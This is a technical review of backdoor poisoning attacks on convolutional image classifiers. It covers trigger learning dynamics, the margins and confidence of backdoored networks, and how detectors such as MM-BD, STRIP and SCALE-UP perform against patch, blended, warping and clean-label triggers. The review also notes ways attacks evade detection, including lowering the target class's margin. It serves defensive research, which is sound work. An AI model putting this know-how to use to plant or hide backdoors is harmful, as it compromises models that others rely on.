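*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) derives the order of learning for a simple network. Each image belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and consists of several patches. One patch contains one of K natural feature vectors u, multiplied by the image's label. Another contains strong random noise, and the rest contain weak noise. The attacker takes m of the n training images, all from the non-target class. In each, the attacker replaces a weak-noise patch with the trigger vector v and flips the label. The trigger and the natural features are mutually orthogonal.

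The network applies each of its filters w_c to every patch x_p and adds up the responses:

F(x) = Σ_c Σ_p φ(w_c · x_p)

The sign of F gives the predicted class. The function φ is z³/3 for values of z between −1 and 1, and linear beyond that. Because φ is flat near zero, a filter that hardly responds to a pattern also learns it slowly. If g is a filter's response to the trigger, then early in training, leaving out constant factors,

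dg/dt ≈ η(m/n)‖v‖²g²

where η is the learning rate. The initial weights are random with a typical size of σ₀, so g starts at about σ₀‖v‖. Solving the equation gives the time at which the response becomes substantial:

T_v ≈ n / (ησ₀m‖v‖³)

The trigger's length appears cubed because a longer trigger produces both a larger initial response and faster growth. The same calculation for a natural feature of length 1, which appears in n/K of the images, gives

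T_u ≈ K / (ησ₀)

The main theorem shows that if m‖v‖² is much larger than n/K, then T_v comes before T_u. With high probability, the attack works on almost all triggered images from T_v onwards, and the network classifies almost all clean images correctly from T_u onwards.

The order therefore depends on how many images share each natural feature. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 images with a trigger of the same length as the natural features. If 5,000 images share each feature, the trigger takes ten times as much time to learn as the features, and it would need to be about 2.2 times their length to be learned at the same time. If only 250 images share each feature, the trigger takes half as much time as the features. In this theory, the network learns a trigger first only if it is strong or frequent enough, and variety within the natural classes makes this easier because fewer images share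 each feature.

The theorem doesn't show that the early start causes the trigger's later dominance. Once the network has learned both kinds of feature, each update shrinks exponentially as the response grows, so the response grows logarithmically. Li and Liu rely largely on the flipped labels to show that the trigger still outweighs the natural features at this stage. If a natural feature outgrew the trigger, the network would misclassify the poisoned samples that contain both, and the loss on those samples would limit that feature's growth. The 2τ derivation depends on the same label conflict, which would apply even if the network learned the trigger last. Li and Liu acknowledge that it is hard to determine how much the trigger's response exceeds the others, so their theory doesn't establish whether triggered images end up with larger margins than clean ones.

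The assumptions are far from real image classifiers. One of them requires the number of values in a patch to be much larger than the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images, that means well over 2.5 billion values per patch, whereas a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

Their experiments found effects in the direction the theory predicts, but the poisoning rate mattered less than predicted. In a CIFAR-10 network with 5% BadNets poisoning, the loss fell faster on poisoned data than on clean data during the first five epochs, and its gradient was larger. Li and Liu also trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits and counted the epochs until the attack success rate stayed above 95%. This took 18 epochs at a poisoning rate of 2%, 11 at 5% and 9 at 10%. According to the formula for T_v, raising the rate fivefold should have made learning five times as fast, but learning was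 only twice as fast.

### Triggers that the network learns slowly

In the same digit experiments, networks learned the trigger more slowly when the training set was smaller. When Li and Liu poisoned 3% of 6,000 digits, the attack succeeded on 95.5% of triggered images, but it took 64 epochs to stay above 95%, compared with 13 epochs at a rate of 10%. The network had probably learned to recognise the digits long before that. With 2,000 digits and a 10% rate, the success rate reached only 69%, although accuracy on clean digits was 99%. Li and Liu don't report the networks' confidence, which would have been useful because learning time varies while the attack, dataset and architecture stay fixed. Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of time, because the number of poisoned samples also varies.

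*BackdoorBench* also found BadNets runs in which the loss was no lower on poisoned training samples than on clean ones, even though the attack success rate on test images was much higher than clean accuracy. The suggested reason is that random cropping during training sometimes cuts off the small patch. The image is then an ordinary frog labelled "bird", which even a network that has learned the backdoor perfectly will classify as a frog. If 10% of the poisoned samples lose their trigger and the network gives each a "bird" probability of 0.001, they add 0.69 to the average poisoned loss. If this explanation is right, the high loss is little evidence of how fast the network learned the trigger. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training their backdoored networks without random cropping or similar alterations.

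They also mention a 2019 study by Shen and Sanghavi in which networks were more accurate on clean samples than on poisoned ones early in training. They note that the study covered only simple BadNets attacks, but BadNets was one of the fast attacks in their own experiments, so some other difference in the set-up must explain the disagreement.

The clearest example of slow learning in *BackdoorBench* is Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned. *BackdoorBench* applied the isolation stage of Li and colleagues' defence, which trains a network while trying to keep each example's loss from falling below a threshold, and then selects the examples with the lowest loss. None of the 500 selected images had a trigger. A random selection would have included about 25, so the poisoned samples seem to have been harder to learn than many clean images. This makes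 sense because the attack deliberately degrades the natural features of the images it poisons.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 selected images were poisoned. The attack poisons only the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a rate of 5% marks half of that class and 10% marks all of it. When every target-class image is marked, the trigger predicts the label as reliably as any natural feature of the class, and the network has no unmarked images of that class to learn from.

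*FLARE* (2024), which presents a method for removing poisoned samples, reports that triggers are not always simpler to learn than natural features, especially in all-to-all and untargeted attacks. In an all-to-all attack, the label depends on both the trigger and the original class. A triggered frog and a triggered dog have different labels, so the network has to recognise the animal before it can learn the whole backdoor, however conspicuous the trigger is.

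If a network had to learn the trigger early to become overconfident, all-to-all attacks should produce little overconfidence. But low confidence under these attacks could have another cause. The trigger shifts each image's label according to its original class, so the network must also be sure of that class. If it can't tell whether a blurry image shows a frog or a toad, it would remain uncertain after the trigger is added.

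### How much a head start is worth

Whether an early start matters depends on how fast margins grow once the network has fitted a pattern. In the one-feature model, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the time spent learning. If the network, at a constant learning rate, fits one pattern at epoch 2 and an equally strong one at epoch 20, the first pattern's lead at epoch T is about ln[(T − 2)/(T − 20)].

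| Epoch T | Lead in margin |
|---|---|
| 21 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.1 |

The lead is large just after the second pattern appears, then shrinks to ln(98/80), or about 0.2, by epoch 100. With two classes, adding 0.2 to a margin of 6.9 raises confidence from 0.9990 to 0.9992.

The common practice of lowering the learning rate during training makes a head start matter more, because the margin depends on the total learning rate accumulated. Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and divided the rate by ten at epochs 20 and 70. On that schedule, a pattern fitted at epoch 2 accumulates 4.4 times as much as one fitted at epoch 20, just before the first cut, so its final margin is larger by ln 4.4, or about 1.5. That difference is no longer negligible, but it raises confidence only from 0.9990 to 0.9998. A pattern fitted at epoch 10 would be only 0.4 behind. Weight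 decay makes a head start matter less, because it pulls the margin towards a fixed value that doesn't depend on when learning began.

The lowest-loss images at epoch 20 provide a rough check. If all patterns grew at the same rate, a trigger fitted at epoch 2 would be 0.6 ahead of a pattern fitted at epoch 10, and most of these images would be poisoned. On CIFAR-10, three quarters of these images were clean. Some may have been as easy as the trigger from the start, but others probably overtook the poisoned samples, which a head start alone can't prevent. Li and colleagues' defence needs the loss threshold to keep the clean images from catching up.

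Li and colleagues also tried to find poisoned samples by their confidence, using networks trained with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the label below 1. This worked poorly against TrojanNN, Blend and Dynamic, three attacks that networks had learned within two epochs in the earlier experiment. They suggest that clean and poisoned samples had similar confidence. This is weak evidence because they infer it from the defence's failure, but it is consistent with what one would expect if early learning leaves no lasting confidence gap when the loss stops favouring ever-larger margins.

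### Feature strength as a common cause

Early learning and large margins could still occur together because both result from a strong, frequent feature. Such a feature has a larger growth constant k in the one-feature model, so it reaches any given margin sooner and ends training with a larger margin.

For example, suppose k is 50 per epoch for a trigger and 5 for a natural feature. The trigger reaches a two-class confidence of 0.99 at about epoch 2, and the natural feature at about epoch 20. At epoch 100, their margins are 8.5 and 6.2. If the natural feature also had a k of 50 but the network started learning it 18 epochs late, its margin at epoch 100 would be 8.3. Almost all of the 2.3 difference therefore comes from strength, although someone who saw only the loss curves might attribute it to the trigger's early start.

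*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that an attacker can steer the training gradient with a single poisoned sample if its trigger is strong enough, so strength can replace repetition entirely. Its guarantees cover whether the attack works and how little it harms performance on clean data, but not the model's confidence.

Consistency between samples should have a similar effect. *BackdoorBench* found that poisoned samples had larger gradients than clean ones, and that for a long period these gradients varied less relative to their average (a higher signal-to-noise ratio). Once the network had classified a poisoned sample correctly, it rarely misclassified it later. Hundreds of samples pushing the weights in the same direction would explain these findings, and would both speed up learning and enlarge the final response.

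The one-feature model leaves out one way the order of learning could matter. Because of gradient starvation, a network that had already memorised each relabelled frog would get little gradient from those frogs for learning the trigger. Learning the trigger early prevents that memorisation. Early learning would then help cause the overconfidence by changing what the network learns afterwards, not by giving the margin extra epochs to grow.

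### Separating the two causes

Introducing the poisoned samples late would separate timing from strength. One network could train on clean and poisoned data together for 100 epochs at a constant learning rate. A second could train on clean data for 50 epochs and then on the same mixture for another 100, so both have equal exposure to the trigger. If learning the trigger before the natural features increases confidence, the second network should have smaller margins on triggered test images. If only strength and exposure matter, the margins should be about equal. Stopping the second network after 50 epochs of the mixture would measure the effect of exposure, which should be ln 2, or about 0.7, under the one-feature model. Repeating the experiment with weak and strong triggers would show how much strength contributes when timing is fixed.

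None of these papers reports such an experiment. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) comes close in one respect. It studies 11 methods for training a network on a sequence of tasks and finds that an attacker can poison the data at any point in the sequence and damage performance on earlier or later tasks. Poisoning therefore doesn't have to begin at the start of training, but damage to a task doesn't show how confident the network is on triggered images.

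Cinà and colleagues also tested networks that had learned natural features before seeing a trigger. They fine-tuned pre-trained ResNets on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. If the pre-training used ImageNet, as is standard for these networks, the ResNets could recognise all ten classes before they saw a trigger. The attack was also all-to-all, so the trigger alone couldn't determine the label. With 15% of the data poisoned, ResNet-50 still gave the attacker's label to 94% of triggered images after 10 epochs and 95% after 50. A trigger can evidently override features that the network learned much earlier. The experiments don't show whether it does so with the same margin as a trigger present from the start, because they report success rates and losses but no comparison with a network trained from scratch.

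## Does the overconfidence appear with patch, blended, warping and clean-label triggers?

Much of the evidence so far comes from BadNets, which uses a conspicuous patch that looks the same in every poisoned sample and always comes with a false label. All three explanations predict a strong response to such a trigger. A blended trigger also repeats across samples and comes with a false label, but it is fainter. A warping trigger comes with a false label too but adds no fixed pattern of pixels. In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so training does not force the network to weigh the trigger against another class's features. These differences suggest that confidence should be highest for patches and lowest for clean-label triggers.

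The papers that compare many attacks mostly test detectors. They report how many networks or images a detector caught, which is related to confidence but doesn't measure it.

### Patches, solid and faint

With MM-BD, Wang and colleagues look for a class with an abnormally large maximum margin. They set aside the class with the highest value, r, and fit a gamma distribution H to the values of the other classes. With K classes, the p-value is

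p = 1 − H(r)^(K−1)

The test flags the network if p is below 0.05, which with ten classes means r is above the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution.

The MM-BD tests used 30 CIFAR-10 networks for each attack and counted a detection only if MM-BD also identified the correct target class. In half the attacks, the poisoned samples came from all nine other classes, and in the other half from a single class.

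| Trigger | Poisoned images | Detected, nine source classes | Detected, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 500 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Single-colour patch | 500 | 100% | 76.7% |
| Blended patch | 1,000 | 100% | 86.7% |
| One brightened pixel | 1,000 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Chessboard | 2,000 | 90.0% | 86.7% |

MM-BD also flagged 4 of the 30 clean networks (13.3%), so one flagged network is weak evidence of a backdoor. But when Wang and colleagues tightened the threshold to 0.005, MM-BD flagged no clean CIFAR-10 networks and still caught 82% of the backdoored ones, so its high detection rates don't depend on a lenient threshold.

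Across all five triggers, MM-BD detected 147 of 150 networks with nine source classes and 127 of 150 with one source class. The linear derivation predicts a difference in this direction, because it guarantees the trigger's advantage only over classes that supplied poisoned samples. But MM-BD still detected most of the single-source networks, so the trigger seems to gain an advantage over the other eight classes too, even though the training labels never required it.

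The "blended" trigger is the same faint 3 × 3 patch as in the capping experiments, not an overlay on the whole image. In the one-feature model, a trigger with a fifth of the strength and twice as many samples has a growth constant 12.5 times smaller, so its margin should be lower by ln 12.5, or about 2.5. MM-BD still detected all 30 networks. The network may amplify the faint patch in its early layers, or a drop of 2.5 may be too small to make the target class indistinguishable from the others.

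A detection by MM-BD doesn't show how confident the network is on any particular photograph. Suppose nine classes can reach a margin of about 20 and the target class can reach 40. MM-BD would flag the network, but confidence computed in 32-bit precision rounds to 1 at either margin.

STRIP, another detector, tests more directly whether the trigger dominates other image content. It overlays other images on the suspicious input and measures the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities. If the trigger dominates, the network predicts the target class whichever image is overlaid, and the entropy stays low. Guo and colleagues, who developed SCALE-UP, compared the two detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.989 and SCALE-UP 0.971.

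STRIP did much worse when the backdoor worked only on images from one class, with an AUROC of 0.617, while SCALE-UP still scored 0.971. STRIP's overlays add features from other classes, and a source-specific trigger can work without overriding those features. How strongly the trigger dominates under STRIP therefore depends on which images the attacker relabeled, as well as on what the trigger looks like.

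### Overlays across the whole image

A full-image overlay repeats the same pattern in every poisoned sample, as a patch does, but it changes each pixel only slightly and leaves the natural features visible across the whole image. The poisoned labels conflict with those features, as they do in BadNets.

The loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* are fairly direct evidence that networks become confident about such triggers, at least on the training images. The average loss on blended poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. An average cross-entropy loss of L implies an average probability of at least e^(−L) for the target label, so a loss of 0.01, for example, would imply an average confidence of at least 0.99.

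For test images, the best evidence comes from Hou and colleagues, who tested 13 attacks, including Chen and colleagues' Blend. They group Blend with WaNet as an attack that alters many pixels subtly. Against Blend on CIFAR-10, their detector IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.998 and an F1 score of 0.960. By the recall bound derived earlier, the F1 score implies that at least 92% of the triggered images kept an average confidence above 0.9 in the networks with enlarged parameters.

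STRIP and SCALE-UP largely failed on the same attack, with AUROCs of 0.453 and 0.644. Both detectors can destroy a faint overlay, so their failure doesn't necessarily mean that the network was less confident about blended triggers than about patches. If STRIP averages two images, it halves the strength of the pattern, and Chen and colleagues found that a weaker overlay succeeds less often.

SCALE-UP's multiplication can erase a blended trigger's pattern. With a mixing factor of 0.1, the overlay moves a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 to between 0.45 and 0.55. Tripling any of these values gives more than 1, so the pixel turns white whatever the pattern was. A patch that contains black or strongly coloured pixels is more likely to stay visible. IBD-PSC avoids the problem because it changes the network, not the image.

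The results for Blend were less uniform on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. IBD-PSC's F1 score fell to 0.833, which implies only that at least 71% of triggered images stayed above the 0.9 threshold. Its AUROC was still 0.989, so triggered and clean images were easy to tell apart, and the threshold may have suited this dataset less well. STRIP did better on this subset than on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.799.

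Blend's stability could come partly from the altered networks drifting towards the target class. Hou and colleagues found that 18% of clean target-class images passed the 0.9 threshold in the Blend network and 17% in the ISSBA network, compared with 0.2% in the BadNets network. But this drift is unlikely to explain why more than 90% of triggered images stay above 0.9, since it keeps only 18% of clean target-class images there.

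### Warping

WaNet tests whether overconfidence requires a fixed trigger pattern. Its trigger is a warp that displaces pixels, so the change in pixel values depends on the image. The network can still learn something that all warped images share, such as the way edges bend.

Wang and colleagues trained ten WaNet networks with 10% poisoning and an average attack success rate of 96%. MM-BD detected the backdoor in all ten. In each network, therefore, some input produces an abnormally large target-class margin, though that input need not resemble a warped photograph.

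WaNet's training also includes near misses, the correctly labelled images with perturbed warps. They could leave the network very confident about the exact warp but not about anything slightly different. To see why, let D(x) be the target logit minus the source logit. Take one frog image with the exact warp, labelled "bird", and the same image with a perturbed warp, labelled "frog". If the network fits both with a margin of at least τ, D is at least τ for the first image and at most −τ for the second. If the two images are a distance ρ apart in pixel space, then somewhere on the line between them the slope of D is at least

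2τ / ρ

The closer the near miss is to the exact warp, the more steeply D must fall between them, but the inequality sets no upper limit on D at the exact warp. If D fell in a straight line from 10 at the exact warp to −10 at the near miss, two-class confidence in the target would be 0.99995 at the exact warp and 0.5 halfway between them. A classifier can therefore be highly confident within a narrow region.

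The region of inputs that activates a WaNet backdoor seems to be narrow in some directions and long in others. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.475 on WaNet for STRIP, which overlays other images on the input, and 0.918 for SCALE-UP, which multiplies the pixel values. Guessing would score 0.5. An overlaid image adds edges that the warp has not bent, so the composite is no longer a properly warped picture. Multiplication leaves every edge where it was until the pixel values reach the maximum. When random noise replaced multiplication, the AUROC was only 0.497.

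However, it can't be extremely narrow. Guo and colleagues added noisy copies of the test images, with noise of magnitude 0.05, to their evaluation set and report that the noise did not significantly affect attack success rates.

Two other attacks suggest that the near misses may not cause the narrowness. ISSBA's attacker controls only the training data and uses no near misses, yet STRIP scored 0.498 on it and the noise test 0.421. The input-aware attack uses something like near misses. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the attacker generates a separate pattern for each image and trains the network so that one image's pattern doesn't work on another. When Hou and colleagues ran STRIP on this attack, it scored 0.962 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that near misses alone aren't enough to defeat STRIP, although it scored only 0.528 on the ImageNet subset.

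WaNet, ISSBA and Blend all make faint changes across the whole image, and STRIP failed against all three on CIFAR-10, so faintness seems to explain its failures better than near-miss training does. One could test this directly by training WaNet networks with and without the near misses, then gradually moving the warp away from the trained one and recording the margin at each step.

The SCALE-UP result for WaNet is also less certain than it looks. When Hou and colleagues reran the version that uses a few clean images to adjust for differences between classes, it scored 0.672, compared with 0.925 in Guo and colleagues' own test. On the ImageNet subset it scored 0.563.

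Hou and colleagues trained their networks with random crops and flips, while Guo and colleagues used no such alterations for WaNet. For this version of the detector, Guo and colleagues also planted weaker backdoors in other classes to make the network behave more normally, because earlier work had found that image-wide triggers make a network unusually sensitive to noisy images. Either difference could have changed how WaNet images responded to multiplication.

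IBD-PSC did better, with an AUROC of 0.984 and an F1 score of 0.956 on CIFAR-10. At least 91% of WaNet's triggered images therefore kept an average confidence above 0.9 in the altered networks, so the average across all of them was at least 0.82. In the separate experiment with larger batch-normalisation parameters, average confidence on WaNet images hardly changed, so it was probably at least 0.82 in the unaltered network too. We can't conclude that it exceeded the confidence on clean images. The altered network's drift towards the target class may also account for some of the stability.

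### What clean labels remove

In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned image might be a frog labelled "bird", and the trigger has to cancel the lead of M that the frog's natural features give "frog". In a clean-label attack, the poisoned image is a bird labelled "bird". If its natural features already give "bird" a lead of N, a trigger that contributes C raises the margin to N + C, and the loss is small even if C is zero.

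The attacker then adds the trigger to a frog, whose margin for "bird" becomes C − M. The attack works only if C is larger than M, and training doesn't force the network to satisfy this condition because the training set contains no poisoned frogs. Even when the attack works, the margin may be small.

Turner and colleagues perturb the target-class images before adding the trigger so that the model learns more from the trigger. If natural features alone give the label a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the label's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. If the perturbation cuts that probability to 0.1, the magnitude rises to 0.9, and much of that gradient can go toward learning the trigger.

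A strong perturbation removes evidence for "bird" and can also make the image look like another class to the network. The trigger must then outweigh the evidence for that other class for the network to fit the label. This partly restores the conflict between image and label that clean labels had removed. The extent depends on the size limit ε and on whether a perturbation designed for one classifier also fools the network under attack.

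Wang and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10 at four poisoning rates, with ten networks at each. The rates are almost certainly shares of the target class's 5,000 images, though the researchers don't specify this. They can't be shares of the whole training set, because the highest rate is 25% and the attack poisons only the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10.

| Share of target class poisoned | Share of whole training set | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Networks MM-BD detected |
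|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.04% | 20 | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 0.15% | 75 | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 0.6% | 300 | 88% | 8 of 10 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 1,250 | 94% | 10 of 10 |

With 20 poisoned images, the trigger already sent more of the other classes' images to the target class than the roughly 1% expected from a network with 89% accuracy and evenly spread errors. But MM-BD's one detection in ten is about what it produces on clean networks, so there is no sign of an abnormal margin at this poisoning rate.

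Both columns of results rise with the number of poisoned images. With only ten networks at each rate, the difference between six and eight detections could easily be chance, but the difference between one and ten is unlikely to be. The attack also needs more poisoned images than BadNets, reaching 94% with 1,250 whereas the dirty-label patch reached 99.9% with 500.

The maximum margin probably overstates the confidence on triggered images more for clean-label attacks than for dirty-label ones. In clean-label training, the trigger appears together with natural features of the target class, and both favour the same label. An optimised input can combine them, while a triggered frog has frog features that work against the trigger. Suppose the trigger adds 9 to the margin for "bird", typical bird features add 7, and the frog's features subtract 7. An input with the trigger and typical bird features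 has a margin of 16, and the triggered frog has a margin of 2. With two classes, the network's confidence that the frog is a bird would be 0.88, even though MM-BD might well detect the backdoor.

Direct measurements of confidence in clean-label attacks come mainly from the DTInspector study. It tested two such attacks, and in both, the network was more confident about most poisoned training images than about clean ones. Those poisoned images belong to the target class, so their margins correspond to N + C. The network could be much less confident about frog images that carry the trigger.

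### Patches and full-image patterns without false labels

Clean-label triggers can also be small, like Turner and colleagues' patch, or spread across the image, like Barni and colleagues' stripes. A third attack, TUAP, uses a targeted universal adversarial perturbation, a faint full-image pattern designed to make a classifier assign most images to one chosen class.

Guo and colleagues tested Turner and colleagues' attack and TUAP. These are the AUROCs for the version of SCALE-UP that needs no clean images:

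| Dataset and network | Detector | Turner and colleagues' attack | TUAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | STRIP | 0.941 | 0.671 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | SCALE-UP | 0.947 | 0.816 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | STRIP | 0.939 | 0.638 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | SCALE-UP | 0.904 | 0.763 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 | STRIP | 0.908 | 0.576 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 | SCALE-UP | 0.846 | 0.858 |

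STRIP always detected Turner and colleagues' attack much better than it detected TUAP. SCALE-UP did too with ResNet-34, but with VGG-19 it detected TUAP slightly better. One possible reason for TUAP's lower scores is that its pattern works partly through features that ordinary networks already associate with the target class. Predictions based on those features might be no more stable than predictions on clean images.

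Compared with the dirty-label results, these scores suggest that the form of the trigger affects STRIP's performance more than the labels do. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.989 for BadNets, which uses a patch with false labels, and 0.941 for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. For faint full-image triggers, it scored between 0.36 and 0.50 with false labels and 0.67 without them. If the missing label conflict made triggered predictions much less stable, the score for Turner and colleagues' attack should have been well below the BadNets score. However, the perturbation in Turner and colleagues' attack may have restored some of the conflict, and Guo and colleagues also made sure that every attack was highly effective.

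Clean-label attacks also differ from one another when the network is altered. In one variant of IBD-PSC, Hou and colleagues enlarged the parameters of all the batch-normalisation layers, not just the later ones. The AUROC was 0.224 for Turner and colleagues' attack but 0.992 for NARCISSUS, another clean-label attack. An AUROC as low as 0.224 means triggered images usually lost more confidence than clean ones. The F1 score for Turner and colleagues' attack was zero, so none of its triggered images stayed above the 0.9 threshold.

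This doesn't show that the original confidence was low. The standard version of IBD-PSC, which scales up parameters only in the later layers, had the highest average scores of the detectors compared on six attacks, including both of these. Hou and colleagues suggest that some triggers resemble ordinary features in the early layers, which would make the two hard to separate by altering those layers. The all-layer variant also detected Blend poorly, with an AUROC of 0.664, so the problem isn't specific to clean-label attacks.

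### Attacks tuned to succeed

Most of these comparisons use attacks that the researchers had already tuned to work well. Guo and colleagues added poisoned samples until the attack success rate was at least 98%. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues chose the number of poisoned images for each pattern to ensure a high success rate, and the chessboard needed four times as many as the BadNets patch. The DTInspector study raised the poisoning rate until the attack success rate passed 95%.

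Tuning partly determines the answer, because a trigger that almost always works must outweigh almost every source image's lead. Suppose the trigger adds a fixed amount C towards the target class, and the source leads follow a normal distribution with standard deviation d. The attack success rate is the share of leads smaller than C, so the average target margin over all triggered images is

average margin = d × Φ⁻¹(ASR)

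where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With an invented d of 3 and two classes, this gives:

| Attack success rate | Average margin | Confidence at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.2 | 0.76 |
| 88% | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| 94% | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| 98% | 6.2 | 0.998 |
| 99.9% | 9.3 | 0.9999 |

In this model, any two attacks with the same success rate have the same average margin, whether the trigger is a patch, a warp or a set of stripes. Tuning every attack to 98% success therefore removes much of the difference between families that a comparison is meant to measure. It also hides the fact that one attack may need many more poisoned samples than another to reach that rate. Real networks can shift each image by a different amount, so the relationship won't be exact. But in the clean-label sweep, detections rose along with the success rate, as expected if both depend on C.

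Two attacks that both count as "highly effective" could also have quite different margins. In this example, going from 98% to 99.9% adds 3.1 to the average margin, almost as much as going from 65% to 94%.

Guo and colleagues tested BadNets at lower poisoning rates. At 0.4%, the attack succeeded on fewer than 70% of triggered images. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 for the triggered images that reached the target class, and lower, though still above 0.8, for all triggered images. So even a poorly learned patch produces stable predictions on the images where the attack succeeds.

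### The measurements side by side

Only the second column of the table below concerns the probabilities that networks gave to the target class, and most of its entries come from poisoned training images. The other columns give indirect evidence. All results are for CIFAR-10, and the MM-BD results for patches come from attacks with nine source classes. Where there are two AUROCs, the first is from Guo and colleagues and the second is from Hou and colleagues. The SCALE-UP figures from Hou and colleagues are for the version that uses clean images. A dash marks a combination that none of these studies tested.

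| Trigger | Direct evidence on confidence | Networks MM-BD detected | STRIP AUROC | SCALE-UP AUROC | IBD-PSC AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | Mean of 0.95 on poisoned training images, 0.92 on clean target-class images | 30 of 30 | 0.989, 0.931 | 0.971, 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Faint 3 × 3 patch | – | 30 of 30 | – | – | – |
| Full-image blend | Loss on poisoned training images almost zero after two epochs | – | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
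| WaNet warp | Plotted mean on triggered test images, probably at least 0.82 | 10 of 10 | 0.475, 0.469 | 0.918, 0.672 | 0.984 |
| Clean-label, Turner and colleagues | Most poisoned training images above clean target-class images | 10 of 10 at the highest poisoning rate | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.224 in the all-layer variant |
| Clean-label, Barni and colleagues' full-image pattern | Most poisoned training images above clean target-class images | – | – | – | – |
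| Clean-label, TUAP | – | – | 0.671 | 0.816 | – |

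## When is the overconfidence weak or absent?

Most of the evidence so far comes from attacks that succeed on nearly every triggered image, in networks trained with standard methods. Weaker backdoors, other training methods and less consistent labels can each reduce the overconfidence, and each provides evidence about its cause.

### Partly learned triggers

Guo and colleagues warn that their detector, SCALE-UP, may fail when the attack success rate is low, because it relies on the network overfitting the trigger. But in the BadNets test at 0.4% poisoning described earlier, fewer than 70% of triggered images were classified as the target class, and the AUROC was still above 0.95 for those images and above 0.8 overall.

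The lower figure is about what one would expect if the failed images looked clean to the detector. The AUROC for a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. If 70% of triggered images succeed and score 0.95, and the other 30% score 0.5, as in guessing, the average is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

Guo and colleagues give only bounds for all three measurements, so this is a consistency check and not an estimate.

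The figure for the successes is more surprising. Suppose again that the trigger adds a fixed amount to the target logit, and that the source class's leads follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. At a success rate of 70%, the successful images have an average margin of 3.1, and 18% of them have a margin below 1 (a two-class confidence below 0.73). If the detector could not distinguish those borderline images from clean ones but ranked all the others perfectly, the AUROC would be only 0.91.

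The score may be higher because there are few borderline images. The network might recognise the trigger in some images and miss it in others, as a specialised trigger detector would. Another possible reason is that brightening the pixels washes out the frog, which leaves less evidence against the target class in images where the trigger only just changed the label. SCALE-UP's score can't distinguish these possibilities, because it records only how often the predicted label stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. A histogram of target-class probabilities for all the triggered images could distinguish them. Two separate peaks would suggest that a partly learned trigger either works with high confidence or hardly works at all.

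### Private training and other regularisers

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the network. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. Wang and colleagues, who developed MM-BD, used DP-SGD to train five CIFAR-10 networks on BadNets data. Accuracy on clean images fell to 58%, and the attack success rate was 88%. Stronger noise would have severely reduced the attack success rate.

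The maximum margins of all ten classes were much smaller than after ordinary training, but MM-BD still flagged all five networks. Wang and colleagues argue that even a private network has to overfit the main features of the trigger, or the trigger couldn't override the rest of the image.

The detections don't show that these networks were very confident. MM-BD compares the classes with one another, and its p-value stays the same if every maximum margin shrinks by the same factor. In the earlier example, nine classes could reach a margin of 20 and the target class 40. If private training divided all ten margins by 10, the target class would stand out just as much, but its highest possible confidence would be 0.86 (if the other nine classes had equal logits), and no input would come near saturation. Large margins and a target-class advantage usually occur together, but in this experiment, limiting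 the growth of the logits shrank the margins in general, as the inflation explanation predicts, without removing the target class's advantage.

Label smoothing should limit confidence more directly. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the training target is 0.91 for the label and 0.01 for every other class. The loss is lowest at a margin of ln 91, or about 4.5, and rises beyond it. The network should therefore be equally confident on the clean and poisoned training images that it fits well. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who tried and failed to find poisoned samples using the confidence of networks trained with label smoothing. But the loss doesn't directly limit margins on inputs far from the training data, so the maximum margin could still be abnormal.

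Mixup, which trains on averages of two images and their labels, should weaken the trigger's dominance over other content. An equal mixture of a poisoned frog and a clean dog contains the trigger at half strength, and its label is half "bird" and half "dog". Predicting "bird" with near certainty would give a high loss on this mixture. Strong weight decay should also cap margins, as in the one-feature model. These are predictions from the training objectives, not measurements of backdoored networks.

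### Clean classes with abnormal margins

A clean network can also have an abnormally large margin. Wang and colleagues trained clean networks on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more in the tenth, "truck". MM-BD raised false alarms only when the imbalance was severe. The one-feature model suggests a reason, since a feature with five times as many examples ends up with a margin larger by ln 5, or 1.6. However, the class-balanced attack described earlier shows that imbalance isn't what makes backdoored networks abnormal.

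In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a clean network with an added reward for a large maximum margin in one class. MM-BD flagged the network with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, although the network's accuracy was 91.4%, about the same as ordinary clean networks. A class's maximum margin can evidently change a great deal with little effect on how the network classifies real photographs. An attacker who controls training can therefore lower the maximum margin of the backdoor's target class to make the backdoor harder to detect.

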